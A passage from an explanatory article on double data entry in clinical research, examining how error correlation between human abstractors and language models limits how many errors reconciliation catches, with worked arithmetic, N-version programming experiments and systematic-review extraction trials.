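# Can Human Reviewers and Language Models Catch Each Other's Errors in Clinical Data Extraction?

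## What is double data entry, and how does a language model fit into it?

Double data entry is a method of quality control in clinical research. Two people record the same data without seeing each other's work, a third person or a program compares the two versions, and every difference sends someone back to the source document. A mistake that only one of the two makes therefore shows up as a disagreement. Data managers have long used the method for typing paper forms into databases, and researchers have used pairs of people in much the same way for the harder job of finding facts in patients' medical records. A large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to instructions, can now do that harder job too, so one of the two readers need not be a person. (A *reader* here is whoever takes a value from a source document, human or model.)

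### One tumour, from report to database

Cancer registries collect standard facts about cancer cases, including tumour size, which they record in millimetres in a three-digit field. *Tumor Size Summary*, from the Kentucky Cancer Registry (KCR), gives fifteen numbered instructions for coding this field.

Suppose a patient's chest X-ray shows a 3.5 cm mass, which surgeons then remove. The pathologist writes a report in ordinary sentences. According to the report, the whole tumour measures 3.7 cm. Part of it is *in situ*, meaning that the cancer cells have not spread beyond the layer where they began, and the invasive part measures 1.4 cm. The correct entry for tumour size is 014. To get it, a reader has to know to use the surgical specimen rather than the X-ray, and the invasive part rather than the whole tumour, and then convert centimetres to millimetres.

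The value can go wrong at each point on the way:

- The reader can miss it. Someone who never opens the pathology report may enter 035 from the X-ray, or 999, the code for an unknown size.
- The reader can misread it, and take 3.7 cm as the size. Perhaps they skimmed the sentence, perhaps they did not know the rule about the invasive part. The entry is 037 either way.
- The reader can find the right measurement and miscode it. Rounding 1.4 cm to the nearest whole centimetre gives 010, and the Maine Cancer Registry warns hospitals against exactly this: they should just move the decimal point.
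- The reader can know that the answer is 014 and type 041.

Some rules also depend on facts elsewhere in the record. If the patient had chemotherapy before the operation, the registry records the largest size from before treatment instead of the size of the specimen. In KCR's example, a mass measures 2.2 cm before chemotherapy and 2.8 cm after removal, and the right code is 022. A reader who has only the pathology report could copy its measurement perfectly and still be wrong. These details matter because size helps determine the stage of many cancers.

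### Copying and interpreting

Of the mistakes above, only 041 is a copying mistake. The others happen while someone works out what the value is.

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) distinguish data entry from medical record abstraction, or chart review, in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. They define data entry as reproducing what is on a structured form, such as the 014 written in a box. In abstraction, a person reads the patient's record and writes the facts a study needs into defined fields. Zozus, Pieper and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records*, point out that abstraction involves some direct matching but commonly also categorising, coding, interpreting, summarising or calculating.

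Nahm (2010), in *Data Accuracy in Medical Record Abstraction*, reports that in traditional drug trials, hospital staff usually abstracted data from the chart onto a paper form. The form then went to a central data centre, where two people each typed in the data. In the web-based systems that have largely replaced paper, hospital staff generally enter each value once, and the software checks it on screen for impossible or inconsistent values.

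Classic double data entry caught only typing errors. If a hospital coordinator mistakenly wrote 037 on the form, two careful typists would both type 037, and the wrong size would go into the database. A second reader could catch that mistake only by repeating the abstraction from the pathology report. This takes far more work than a second round of typing, but the need is also greater, since abstraction had a far higher error rate than typing when Garza and colleagues pooled the published studies.

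A language model working on free-text reports is doing abstraction. Evidence from typists carries over to it only in part.

### Comparing, reconciling, adjudicating

The Society for Clinical Data Management, a professional body, describes several versions of the procedure in its practice guidance, in the chapter *Data Entry Processes* (2024). The fullest version has four steps, and they work for abstraction as well as for typing:

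1. One reader opens the source and fills in every field.
2. Another reader does the same from the same source, without access to the first reader's values.
3. Someone, usually with software, lines up the two versions and marks each field where they differ.
4. An adjudicator, the person who decides which value is right, goes back to the source for each marked field and settles it.

*Reconciliation* means comparing the versions and settling the differences. If one reader enters 014 for the tumour and the other enters 037, the adjudicator opens the report, applies the rule about the invasive part and keeps 014. If one enters 037 and the other 035, both are wrong, but the mismatch still flags the field, so the adjudicator has a chance to correct it. If both enter 037, the field isn't flagged. A field that both readers get wrong is a *shared error*, and reconciliation cannot find it when the two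 wrong values are identical.

Cheaper versions drop the third person. In the chapter's "blind verification", the system alerts the second typist when an entry differs from the first typist's, but doesn't show the earlier value. The second typist checks the form again, and their final entry overwrites the first typist's. In "interactive verification", the second typist resolves the differences while seeing the first typist's values.

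In single entry with review, the second person checks the first person's values against the source instead of extracting them independently. This is *verification* in the ordinary sense. The verifier decides whether a recorded value such as 037 looks right, whereas a second reader in double entry has to find the tumour size themselves. The chapter recommends double entry mainly where random keystroke errors are frequent or would seriously affect the analysis, and it allows that single entry with a good manual review may be better for free text.

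### What the model does with a report

A language model generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. To use one for extraction, a program combines the report and a list of fields into a long instruction (a *prompt*). The prompt gives each field's definition, permitted values and any coding rules, and specifies a fixed format for the answers. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, took their field descriptions from the registries' data dictionary and their coding rules from a national manual. They had each model return a code and an explanation of the choice, without giving it any worked examples. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, built a system for Hungarian pathology reports in which researchers write a rule for each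 column they want. The software checks that the output is well formed, queries the model again up to three times if it is not, and puts the results into a spreadsheet. This kind of check can confirm that a tumour size has three digits, but not that the digits are correct.

A whole patient record is much longer than one report, so people have to decide how much of it to give the model. The patients in the study by Fuchs and colleagues had a median of 202 reports each. The researchers kept only five types of report, dated from 60 days before the diagnosis to 365 days after it, which reduced the median to 39. If the only mention of a tumour's size was in an excluded report, the pipeline would miss it. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, instead ran the model on one portion of the notes at a time and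 merged the answers with fixed rules. So when a "model reader" makes a mistake, the cause may be the model, the field definition, the choice of documents or the merging.

Hospitals are already buying such systems. In November, Pennic (2026) reported in *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction* that Fairview, a US health system, had chosen a vendor's software for its stroke, cancer and cardiology registries, with an advertised time saving of more than 70%. Research groups also use models to rebuild existing databases, as Neuse and colleagues did at Mount Sinai in New York. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes using models to fill in trial forms from radiation oncology notes.

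### Three ways to divide the work

The model can be a **blind second reader**. A person abstracts the record as before, the model extracts the same fields separately, and an adjudicator settles the differences. This is ordinary double data entry with the model replacing one of the two people, so it saves only that person's reading. A wrong value gets through if the person and the model both produce it, or if the adjudicator chooses it.

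The model can also **draft while a person verifies**. In the interface that Neuse and colleagues built, a clinician sees the model's value for each field beside a timeline of the patient's notes, and one click opens the note with the supporting passage highlighted. The clinician then accepts or corrects the value. This spares the person most of the searching, which is the slow part of abstraction. But people tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The highlighting also leads the reviewer to the passage behind the model's value, so if the right measurement is in another note, the reviewer has to think of looking there.

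A person can also **review only selected fields**, while the rest go from the model into the database unread. Fields might be selected by how much they matter to the study, how badly the model does on them, or whether their values fail an automatic check. Clinical research has long used similar approaches. *Data Entry Processes* advises fitting the procedure to the quality each field needs, and Zozus and colleagues note that trial monitors routinely compare only a percentage of the values on a form with the medical record. Of the three arrangements, this one requires the least human review, but it depends most on the advance decision about which fields to review, because every model error in an unread field survives unless an automatic check catches it.

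### Agreement is not accuracy

Comparing these arrangements requires counting mistakes, which people do in two ways. The *error rate* is the number of wrong values divided by the number of values inspected. Calculating it requires a *reference standard*, a set of values that the researchers treat as true. The *discrepancy rate* is the share of fields on which two readers differ, regardless of who is right, so it requires only their two versions. Garza and colleagues stress that only the discrepancy rate can be calculated without a reference standard, and that measures of agreement may differ substantially from measures of accuracy.

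An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two pairs of readers work on the same 1,000 fields, and each reader gets 60 fields wrong, an error rate of 6%. The readers in the first pair share 40 of those errors, with the same wrong value each time, while the readers in the second pair share none.

| | Pair with overlapping errors | Pair with separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each reader | 6% | 6% |
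| Fields where both give the same wrong value | 40 | 0 |
| Fields where the readers differ | 40 | 120 |
| Discrepancy rate | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong values left after perfect adjudication | 40 | 0 |

The pair that agrees more often produces the worse database. By chance, two readers with these error rates would both be wrong on about 4 fields in 1,000 (0.06 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 3.6). In the first pair, both readers are wrong on 40. This excess over chance is called *error correlation*. The second pair has *complementary error profiles*, meaning each reader is right where the other is wrong. People who pair a human reader with a model hope for this pattern.

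Two readers can also differ without either being careless. Posta and colleagues found that their system and the human curators sometimes chose different diameters from the same report, one recording the size of the invasive part and the other the size of the whole lesion. KCR's rules determine which diameter to record. If a study defines the field only as "tumour size", both answers are defensible and the definition is at fault. Posta and colleagues also counted a mismatch when the model returned "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" and the curators had recorded the broader "adenocarcinoma".

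A reference standard can also contain errors, because it is usually the work of earlier human readers. In the radiation oncology study, a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine test data did not match the reviewed values, so scoring a model against those data could count correct answers as errors. Error rates also depend on the counting rules. Some studies count a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while others allow a few days either way. Garza and colleagues warn that choices like this can change an error rate by a factor of two or more.

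Some researchers decline to name a reference standard. *Data accuracy in the Ontario birth Registry* compared the original entries with auditors' second abstraction of patients' charts and treated neither as the gold standard, because charts can be incomplete or illegible. At some hospitals, the nurse who made the original entry was also caring for the patient at the time and may have known more than the chart contained. The researchers instead reported agreement, and argued that high agreement suggests high validity. That inference is reasonable if the two sources tend to have errors in different places, but sources that share the same errors would also agree closely.

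## When does a second reader catch the first reader's errors?

Reconciliation cannot find a mistake that both readers make identically, so the second reader's overall error rate matters less than their error rate on the fields the first reader got wrong. The two rates are equal only if the readers' errors are independent.

### The arithmetic

Suppose readers A and B have error rates *a* and *b*. Their errors are *independent* if B is equally likely to be wrong about a field whether or not A is. B then errs on a fraction *b* of the fields that A got wrong, so both are wrong on a fraction *ab* of all fields.

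To allow for errors that go together, score each field 1 for a reader who got it wrong and 0 for a reader who got it right. The error correlation *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between A's column of scores and B's. It is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the readers tend to fail on the same fields. For columns of ones and zeros, the covariance is the shared-error rate minus *ab*, and the standard deviations are √(*a*(1−*a*)) and √(*b*(1−*b*)). A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the shared-error rate *s* is

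*s* = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1−*a*)*b*(1−*b*))

Some shared errors still come to light, because two readers can be wrong in different ways. Let *m* be the share of shared errors in which both give the same wrong value. The readers then differ wherever only A is wrong (a rate of *a* − *s*), wherever only B is wrong (*b* − *s*), and wherever both are wrong with different values ((1−*m*)*s*). Adding these gives the discrepancy rate *d*:

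*d* = *a* + *b* − (1+*m*)*s*

For a yes-or-no field, *m* is always 1 because there is only one wrong answer. For a three-digit tumour size, it could be much lower, although two readers who break the same coding rule will probably record the same wrong number. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version of *m* as its main measure for pairs of models. This is how often both models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

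In this example, two readers each get 6.57% of the same 10,000 fields wrong, which is the average for record abstraction in the studies that Garza and colleagues pooled. The value of *m* is 1, the worst case.

| | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each reader | 657 | 657 |
| Shared errors | 43 | 227 |
| Disagreements | 1,228 | 860 |
| Fields on which the readers agree | 87.7% | 91.4% |
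| Share of A's errors that B catches | 93% | 65% |

The correlated pair gives the adjudicator 30% less work but leaves more than five times as many errors in the database.

When the two readers are equally accurate, the share of A's errors that B catches simplifies to (1−*a*)(1−*r*). If *a* is already small, making both readers more careful hardly changes this share, though it leaves fewer errors to catch. Halving *r* from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the share from 65% to 79%.

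A correlation of 0.3 is at least plausible for a person and a model. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, compared people and four AI models on 999 images. People's correctness correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while pairs of models correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. But judging images is very different from reading medical charts, and anyone who wants *r* for a real abstraction project has to estimate it from data in which the shared errors are hidden.

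The table also assumes an adjudicator who is always right. If the adjudicator settles a share *c* of the flagged fields wrongly, the rate of wrong values left in the database is

*ms* + *cd*

With *c* at 5%, the independent pair leaves 43 + 61 = 104 wrong values, and the correlated pair leaves 227 + 43 = 270. A better adjudicator would help the independent pair, since the adjudicator's mistakes account for most of its remaining errors. It would do little for the correlated pair, because most of those errors never reach the adjudicator.

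### Twenty-seven programs that should have failed separately

Keeping the readers from talking to each other does not guarantee that *r* will be near zero. Software engineers once assumed that such separation would be enough. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification without communicating, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and the majority output wins. The reliability that its advocates expected depended on the versions failing independently.

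Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

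Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about a hundred standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Being taught in the same classroom doesn't explain the overlap, because one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323 inputs where one of the Virginia programs failed.

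The faults look similar to errors in clinical data abstraction. Some were slips that other programs did not share, such as typing *i* where *j* belonged. The shared faults were mostly misunderstandings. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". In clinical extraction, a second reader would be unlikely to repeat a slip such as typing 041 for 014, but many readers could make the same mistake if they did not know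 the rule about the invasive part of a tumour.

The experiment used one small programming problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The main finding has since held up with AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the same specification and kept 48 of the resulting programs after the same 200-test screen. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This fault appeared in programs from several companies' agents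 and in all three programming languages.

Extra versions generally improved reliability even though their failures were correlated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the 1986 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs. For the coding agents, voting in threes cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the solutions came from a single model.

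### Some fields are hard for everyone

People who never communicate can still keep failing in the same places. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how this can happen without copying or shared training, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine a large population of possible readers, and let θ be the proportion of them who would get a given field wrong. Pick two readers at random, separately. On that one field, the chance that both are wrong is θ × θ, exactly as independence requires. But a study has many fields, and θ is different for each. Over the whole study, the shared-error rate is the average of θ², and the average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance:

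*s* = *a*² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every field is equally hard. Otherwise the shared-error rate is above *a*², and readers whose errors are independent on each field have correlated errors over the whole study. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Seeing one tail makes the 0.6 condition a little more likely. In the same way, one reader's error on a field is evidence that the field is hard.

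The effect is tiny for the coins but can be large for charts. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 fields are easy, with θ at 2%, and 1,000 are hard, with θ at 47.7%. The hard fields might include tumour sizes in patients who had chemotherapy before surgery. Two readers who have never met would each make 180 errors on the easy fields and 477 on the hard ones, again 657 in total. Both would be wrong on about 4 easy fields and 227 hard ones, giving 231 shared errors and an error correlation of 0.31.

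Difficulty alone produces a correlation as high as 0.3 only when a small part of the form accounts for most of the mistakes. If the easy fields had an error rate of 5% and the hard ones 20.7%, each reader would still make 657 errors, but the two readers would share only 65 of them and *r* would be about 0.04.

The fields on which readers disagree also tend to be harder for the adjudicator. In the sharper example, the two readers differ on 852 fields, 499 of which are hard. An adjudicator no better than the readers, with the same 6.57% error rate over the whole form, would get 29% of the flagged fields wrong. That would leave 476 errors in the database, a modest improvement on the 657 from one reader working alone. Real adjudicators are often more expert and can see both candidate values, so they ought to do better. But a project that estimates *c* from the adjudicator's record on ordinary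 fields will be too optimistic.

Where θ is above one half, most readers get the field wrong, and Eckhardt and Lee show that adding readers and taking a vote then makes the result worse. This would happen with a coding rule that most abstractors misunderstand. Going back to the source helps with such a field only if the adjudicator knows the rule.

### Readers who find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw both readers from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, relaxed this. They supposed that two programs come from different methods of working, each with its own pattern of difficulty. A field then has one θ for readers of A's kind and another for readers of B's kind, and the shared-error rate becomes

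*s* = *ab* + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the fields that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the pair shares fewer errors than independent readers would. This would happen in the running example if each reader still had 1,000 hard fields but no field was hard for both.

| | All fields equally hard | The same 1,000 fields hard for both | A different 1,000 hard for each |
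|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by each reader | 657 | 657 | 657 |
| Shared errors | 43 | 231 | 22 |
| Disagreements | 1,228 | 852 | 1,270 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.31 | −0.03 |

Two readers have *complementary error profiles*, in the strict sense, when *s* is below *ab*, or equivalently when *r* is negative. Learning that A got a field wrong then makes it more likely that B got it right. For accurate readers, *r* can't fall far below zero. If each has an error rate of 6.57%, they share no errors at all once *r* reaches −0.07. Lowering *r* from 0 to that limit would prevent only 43 shared errors per 10,000 fields, whereas lowering it from 0.3 to 0 would prevent 184. In practice, a project needs a person and a model to share clearly fewer errors than two people would, which is a weaker requirement than strict complementarity.

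In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) define a clinician and a model as complementary to the extent that they break down "through different mechanisms and on different cases". They want each health system to measure how much the two's failures overlap on its own cases before it deploys a tool.

Littlewood and Miller's formula supports some optimism about mixed pairs because, on the assumptions above, a person and a model cannot share more errors than the average of what two people share and what two models share. But this guarantee is weak, because the number of shared errors depends on how accurate the readers are as well as how much they differ. A partner who gets 40% of the fields wrong, with errors unrelated to the person's, would share 263 errors with the person, more than the 231 that a second person shares in the sharper example. Littlewood and colleagues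 make the same point about software, where a very different but less reliable method can be the worse choice. They also saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application, so someone has to measure the correlation.

Asking a language model to think differently also doesn't seem to be enough. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people's and models' errors in forecasting were positively correlated. With one exception, the correlation stayed positive when models were prompted to correct for human errors, argue against the human's reasoning, or rely on other information.

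### When the pair beats one reader alone

If the gap in accuracy between the person and the model is large enough, the less accurate one is not worth including. How large the gap must be depends on who or what resolves their disagreements.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied how a program can combine two answers when nobody goes back to the source. They showed 4,800 distorted photographs to 145 people and five image-recognition networks, and each person or network sorted images into 16 categories. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the networks gave a probability for every category. The program weighted the answers by how confident each side was.

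Steyvers and colleagues set a demanding benchmark. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, speak of complementarity when a team outperforms humans alone or AI alone. Steyvers and colleagues instead asked when a person and a machine do better than two people *and* better than two machines. In their theory each reader has a strength *D*, which measures how far the reader's internal score for the right answer stands above the scores for wrong ones, in standard deviations. Write *D*<sub>H</sub> for the human and *D*<sub>M</sub> for the machine. The squared strength of each kind of pair is then:

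- a person and a machine: (*D*<sub>H</sub>² + *D*<sub>M</sub>² − 2ρ*D*<sub>H</sub>*D*<sub>M</sub>) / (1 − ρ²)
- two people: 2*D*<sub>H</sub>² / (1 + ρ<sub>HH</sub>)
- two machines: 2*D*<sub>M</sub>² / (1 + ρ<sub>MM</sub>)

The mixed pair outperforms both two people and two machines when its figure is larger than both of theirs. The correlation between the internal confidence scores of a person and a machine is ρ, which is related to *r* but isn't the same number. In the photograph experiment, ρ was about 0.33, compared with 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. With those values, the mixed pair outperforms the others as long as a weaker machine has at least 79% of the person's strength, or a weaker person has at least 72% of the machine's.

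For a field with only two possible values, these limits translate into error rates. A person who gets 6.57% wrong would gain more from a machine than from a second person if the machine's error rate was below about 12%. Below about 1.8%, two machines would do better than one machine and the person. The correlations behind these figures come from photographs, so the figures are only a rough guide to charts. But they show that a much less accurate partner can still be the better choice, up to a point, whether that partner is the machine or the person.

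In theory, a mixed pair with ideal weighting never does worse than its stronger reader alone. Its squared strength exceeds the stronger reader's by (*D*<sub>weak</sub> − ρ*D*<sub>strong</sub>)² / (1 − ρ²), which is never negative and is zero only when the weaker reader's strength is exactly ρ times the stronger's. But ideal weighting is hard to achieve. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists two requirements for a human-machine team to outperform its members: their errors must differ, and each side must be more confident when it is more likely to be right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets, and the methods they tried for combining human and AI judgements added little, on average, to the better of the two sources.

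Double data entry has an advantage here because the adjudicator can check the report, so confidence scores are unnecessary. If the two readers give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, double data entry beats the better reader exactly when the adjudicator gets fewer of the disagreements wrong than that reader did.

Suppose the person still gets 657 of the 10,000 fields wrong, but the model gets only 200 wrong and *r* is 0.3. They share 117 errors, so the person catches 83 of the model's 200. The readers disagree on 623 fields, and the model is right on 540 of them. If an adjudicator settles more than 83 of the 623 disagreements wrongly (about 13%), the database will have more errors than if the project had used the model's values unchecked.

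## What have studies of paired human readers found?

Studies of typists copying from a form provide the cleanest test of this arithmetic, because the right answers are on the form and researchers can count errors with little dispute.

### Typing a form twice

Garza and colleagues collected error rates from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. They dropped nine outliers and calculated a pooled rate for each method of getting data into a database.

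| Method | Pooled error rate | Range, in errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | 6.57% | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 2 to 358 |
| Single data entry | 0.29% | 4 to 650 |
| Double data entry | 0.14% | 4 to 33 |

On these figures, typing everything twice cuts errors from 29 to 14 per 10,000 fields. If the errors were independent and the adjudicator perfect, the rate would fall to 0.29% of 0.29%, or less than one field in 100,000.

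The comparison behind that halving is weak, though. Garza and colleagues point out that only eight of the papers had a comparator. Most reported the error rate of one database and described how the team had handled the data. Teams that expected trouble with their forms may have been more likely to type them twice. Some single-entry systems also flagged impossible values on screen, which lowers the error rate that double entry is compared against. Garza and colleagues suspect that the biases in this literature make the methods look more alike than they are. In their review, one person took the error rates from the papers. When the same person redid a tenth of the papers at least a year later, reliability was 97% for the number of fields but only 85% for the number of errors.

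Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues compared two ways of checking typed data in *A comparison of error detection rates* (2003), using the same 560 forms from Japan's kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed the forms once and got 358 of 104,720 fields (0.34%) wrong. The researchers then measured how many of those errors each check would find. In double data entry, an operator typed the forms again. In reading aloud, a common method in Japan, one operator read out the typed values while another compared them with the paper form. The researchers tried each check with the operator who had made the original entries and with a different one.

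| Check | Share of errors found | Errors missed, out of 358 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing again, different operator | 88.3% | 42 |
| Typing again, same operator | 69.0% | 111 |
| Reading aloud, different operator | 59.5% | 145 |
| Reading aloud, same operator | 39.9% | 215 |

Typing again took 74.8 hours in total, compared with 57.9 for reading aloud, so it found many more errors for about 29% more time.

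Even the best of the four checks fell well short of independence. If the check had been independent, the second typist would have missed about one of the 358 errors, but 42 were missed.

The detection rates don't separate errors missed because both typists made the same wrong entry from disagreements that someone settled wrongly. If all 42 misses were identical wrong entries, the error correlation between two typists was about 0.11. If the typists' errors were independent, someone must have settled about one in nine of the flagged errors wrongly.

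Repeated errors seem to account for a good part of the misses. When operators retyped their own forms, they missed 111 errors, compared with 42 when a different operator did the retyping. If disagreements were settled equally well in both conditions, the 69 additional misses must be errors that the operators made twice. Someone who reads a badly written 7 as a 1 will probably do so again next week, and a colleague may do so too, though less often.

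A little bad handwriting would be enough to produce the overlap between different typists' errors. Suppose 3% of the fields were ambiguous enough to mislead 12% of typists, and every typist got the other 97% right. The overall error rate would be about 0.36%, close to what Kawado and colleagues observed, and a second typist would repeat 12% of the first typist's errors.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry (typing the data twice), single entry with a visual check, or single entry alone. Each student entered 30 data sheets. Visual checking left about thirty times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry alone. Because of these errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye ended up with a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a questionnaire's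 items measure the same thing.

*Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (2011) reports a similar gap, with visual checking leaving 25 times as many errors as double entry. Reading aloud did better than in Kawado and colleagues' study, leaving a tenth as many errors as visual checking. It left about two and a half times as many errors as double entry, and although that difference was not statistically significant, this is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

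Some teams treat data as correct once the disagreements found by double entry are resolved. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* covers four study sites with about 5.5 million entered values. Comparing the two versions revealed 46,190 errors, and the rate varied more than a hundredfold between sites, from 0.015% to 2.12%. After a laboratory supervisor confirmed and corrected these errors, the paper reports a final error rate of 0% for every site. That rate shows only that no known disagreements remained. If these typists made identical errors as often as Kawado's typists missed errors, roughly 3,000 wrong values would remain in the database.

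*Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases* (Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin, 2008) found error rates of 2.3% to 26.9%, far above the usual rates for copying. Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but others came from people misinterpreting the original documents.

### Two people reading the same article

The better experiments on interpretation come from systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the trials on a question and often combine the results statistically in a *meta-analysis*. Someone has to read each published article and record what the trial did and found. Articles are tidier than patients' charts, but the reader still has to decide which of several numbers belongs on the extraction form.

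Choosing which data to extract seems to cause more errors than copying them. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes a comparison by Carroll and colleagues of three reviews that covered the same eight trials. Carroll's team used its own review as the reference standard. In the other two reviews, the reviewers had selected the wrong data 8% to 42% of the time and recorded inaccurate values 8% to 17% of the time, depending on the outcome.

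When Mathes and colleagues searched the literature in December 2016, they found only one study that compared two ways of using a second reader. That study, *Comparison of single versus double data extraction* by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, had two pairs of reviewers extract data from 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. In one pair, both reviewers extracted the data separately and then resolved their differences. In the other, one reviewer extracted the data and the other checked it. The four reviewers did not know what the study was testing.

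A 2006 study found an error rate of 14.5% for independent extraction and 17.7% for extraction with verification. The difference was statistically significant but only 3.2 percentage points, and independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. Neither method gave a pooled result significantly different from the one based on the reference data in any of the six meta-analyses. One reviewer produced the reference data and an experienced statistician verified them, so they could contain the same kinds of errors being counted.

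Two later papers have misinterpreted this result. Verification led to 21.7% more errors than independent extraction, in relative terms. Mathes and colleagues correctly label this as a relative difference in their table, but in their text they call it a risk difference, which would mean 21.7 percentage points, even though one of them had extracted the data for their review and another had verified it. *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* gives what looks like the same figure as the increase in errors from relying on a single extractor, but the "single" extraction in Buscemi's study included a second person who checked the work. Because the number itself is correct in both papers, checking that it had been copied accurately would not have caught either mistake.

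The two pairs also agreed with each other on only 28% of the data. If one data set is wrong on 14.5% of items and the other on 17.7%, both must be right on at least 67.8% of them. The 28% must therefore come from a stricter way of counting or from a different set of items. Perhaps the two pairs described the same fact in different words. The discrepancy rate is therefore a poor measure here of how many values were wrong.

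A larger trial found an even smaller advantage for independent extraction. Li (2025), in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction*, describes the design. Fifty-two people worked in 26 pairs, each with one more experienced and one less experienced reader. "More experienced" meant that the person had authored at least three published systematic reviews. Each pair extracted data from six articles, two by each of three methods, in random order:

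- **Independent abstraction.** Both readers extracted everything separately, compared their answers and discussed the differences until they agreed.
- **Regular verification.** The less experienced reader extracted the data. The more experienced one checked it, then changed values or discussed them with the first reader.
- **Verification with software.** The procedure was the same, but the first reader used a program that linked each value to its place in the article, which appeared beside the form.

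*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) measured errors against an answer key written by two experienced reviewers. The error rates were 15% for independent abstraction, 16% for regular verification and 17% for verification with software that linked to the source. The links did not make verification more accurate. The odds of an error were 12% higher with the software than with independent abstraction (95% confidence interval 3% to 22%).

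Independent abstraction took about 66 minutes longer per article than regular verification. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report a median of 121 items per article in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*. At that length, a one-percentage-point difference in error rate is 1.2 items, so a team choosing independent abstraction would spend about an extra hour per article to remove about one wrong value.

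Neither study shows how much a second reader adds to one reader working alone, because both compare two ways of using a second reader. In *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, E, Saldanha and colleagues examined what each person in the independent arm of Li's trial had recorded. The less experienced readers had an error rate of 21% and the more experienced ones 19%. After the pairs reconciled their answers, the rate was 15%, so the second reader and the discussion removed only about a quarter of the errors.

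### A hundred students and twenty trials

In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly measured errors before and after double extraction. They recruited 100 postgraduate students at institutions in China that teach evidence-based medicine. The students extracted data on harmful side effects from ten trials of drugs and ten trials of other treatments. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the drug trials tested whether the antibiotic amoxicillin causes diarrhoea, and the other ten compared infections after two kinds of surgery for a broken wrist.

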